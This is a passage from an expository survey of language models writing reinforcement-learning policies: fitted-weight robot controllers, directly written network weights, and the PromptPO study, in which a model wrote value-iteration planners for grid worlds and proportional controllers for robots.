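Some agents build programs that combine written code with fitted numbers. In Ahmed and colleagues' system for simulated robots, the language model writes formulas for quantities such as the angle of a joint or a regular rhythm for walking. A random search then finds a table of weights that set how strongly each quantity affects each motor. On nine of ten robot tasks, the resulting controllers beat program-writing methods that rely on planning. Part of each controller is readable code, but its behaviour also depends on the weights.

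Language models can also write a small network's weights directly, without training. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), language models wrote every weight of small policy networks from a description of the task. In all 18 runs, across three simple environments, the first network achieved the best possible probability of success. A separate program calculated this probability exactly. The environments were small enough for such a calculation, so the result provides little evidence about writing the weights of a large network.

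### What does a language model write when told to maximise?

In the code world model experiments, people had already decided to use a planner. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, left that decision to the language model. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the reward function and a description of the possible observations and actions, but not the rules for how actions change the environment. Their system, PromptPO, prompted the model for Python policies that maximise total reward, ran them, and returned the results so it could try again.

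In randomly generated grid worlds, the model wrote explicit maximizers without being told to plan. Some used Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the cheapest route through a network of points. Others used value iteration, which repeatedly calculates the value of each position s as

V(s) = max over actions of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r + V(s′))

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to position s′, and r is the immediate reward. Suppose each step costs 1 and the next square is worth 990, but the move succeeds only half the time and otherwise leaves the player in place. The current square is then worth 988, because leaving it takes two steps on average. A reliable move to a square worth 985 would give only 984, so the program chooses the unreliable move. The written policies estimated the probabilities from experience and ran the planning algorithm again at every step.

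The same language model did not write planners for robots. It wrote proportional controllers, which push harder the further a robot is from its target:

action = k × (target − current position)

The agent then adjusted k after seeing the results. It wrote rules of thumb for insulin dosing, traffic control and pandemic restrictions. Asking the agent to maximise reward therefore did not always lead it to build a system that itself maximises reward.

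PromptPO matched or beat the best reinforcement learning baseline in 15 of 19 environments, usually with much less practice. It was weaker on simulated robots that require precise control of each joint. Neither approach fully solved two of the five grid worlds. The model's prior knowledge also helped. In one test, the model reproduced a maze from public documentation, so the researchers replaced the maze with a new one.

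*COvolve* (2026) reports a larger advantage for written policies. Networks trained with standard methods scored close to zero on its harder tasks. But a language model had generated those tasks alongside the code policies, so the tasks may suit programs better than networks. The language model also failed when it had to write a policy for the hardest tasks without working through easier ones first.

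PromptPO also partly constrained the form of the answer. Its prompt asked for a Python class that turns an observation into an action, which makes a hand-written program the obvious choice, while AI4AI-Bench's rules allow only a network. A fairer test would accept both and give the agent enough compute to train a network. It would include grid worlds, where planning works well, and robots with many joints, where training has the advantage, to show whether the agent can choose the form that suits the task.
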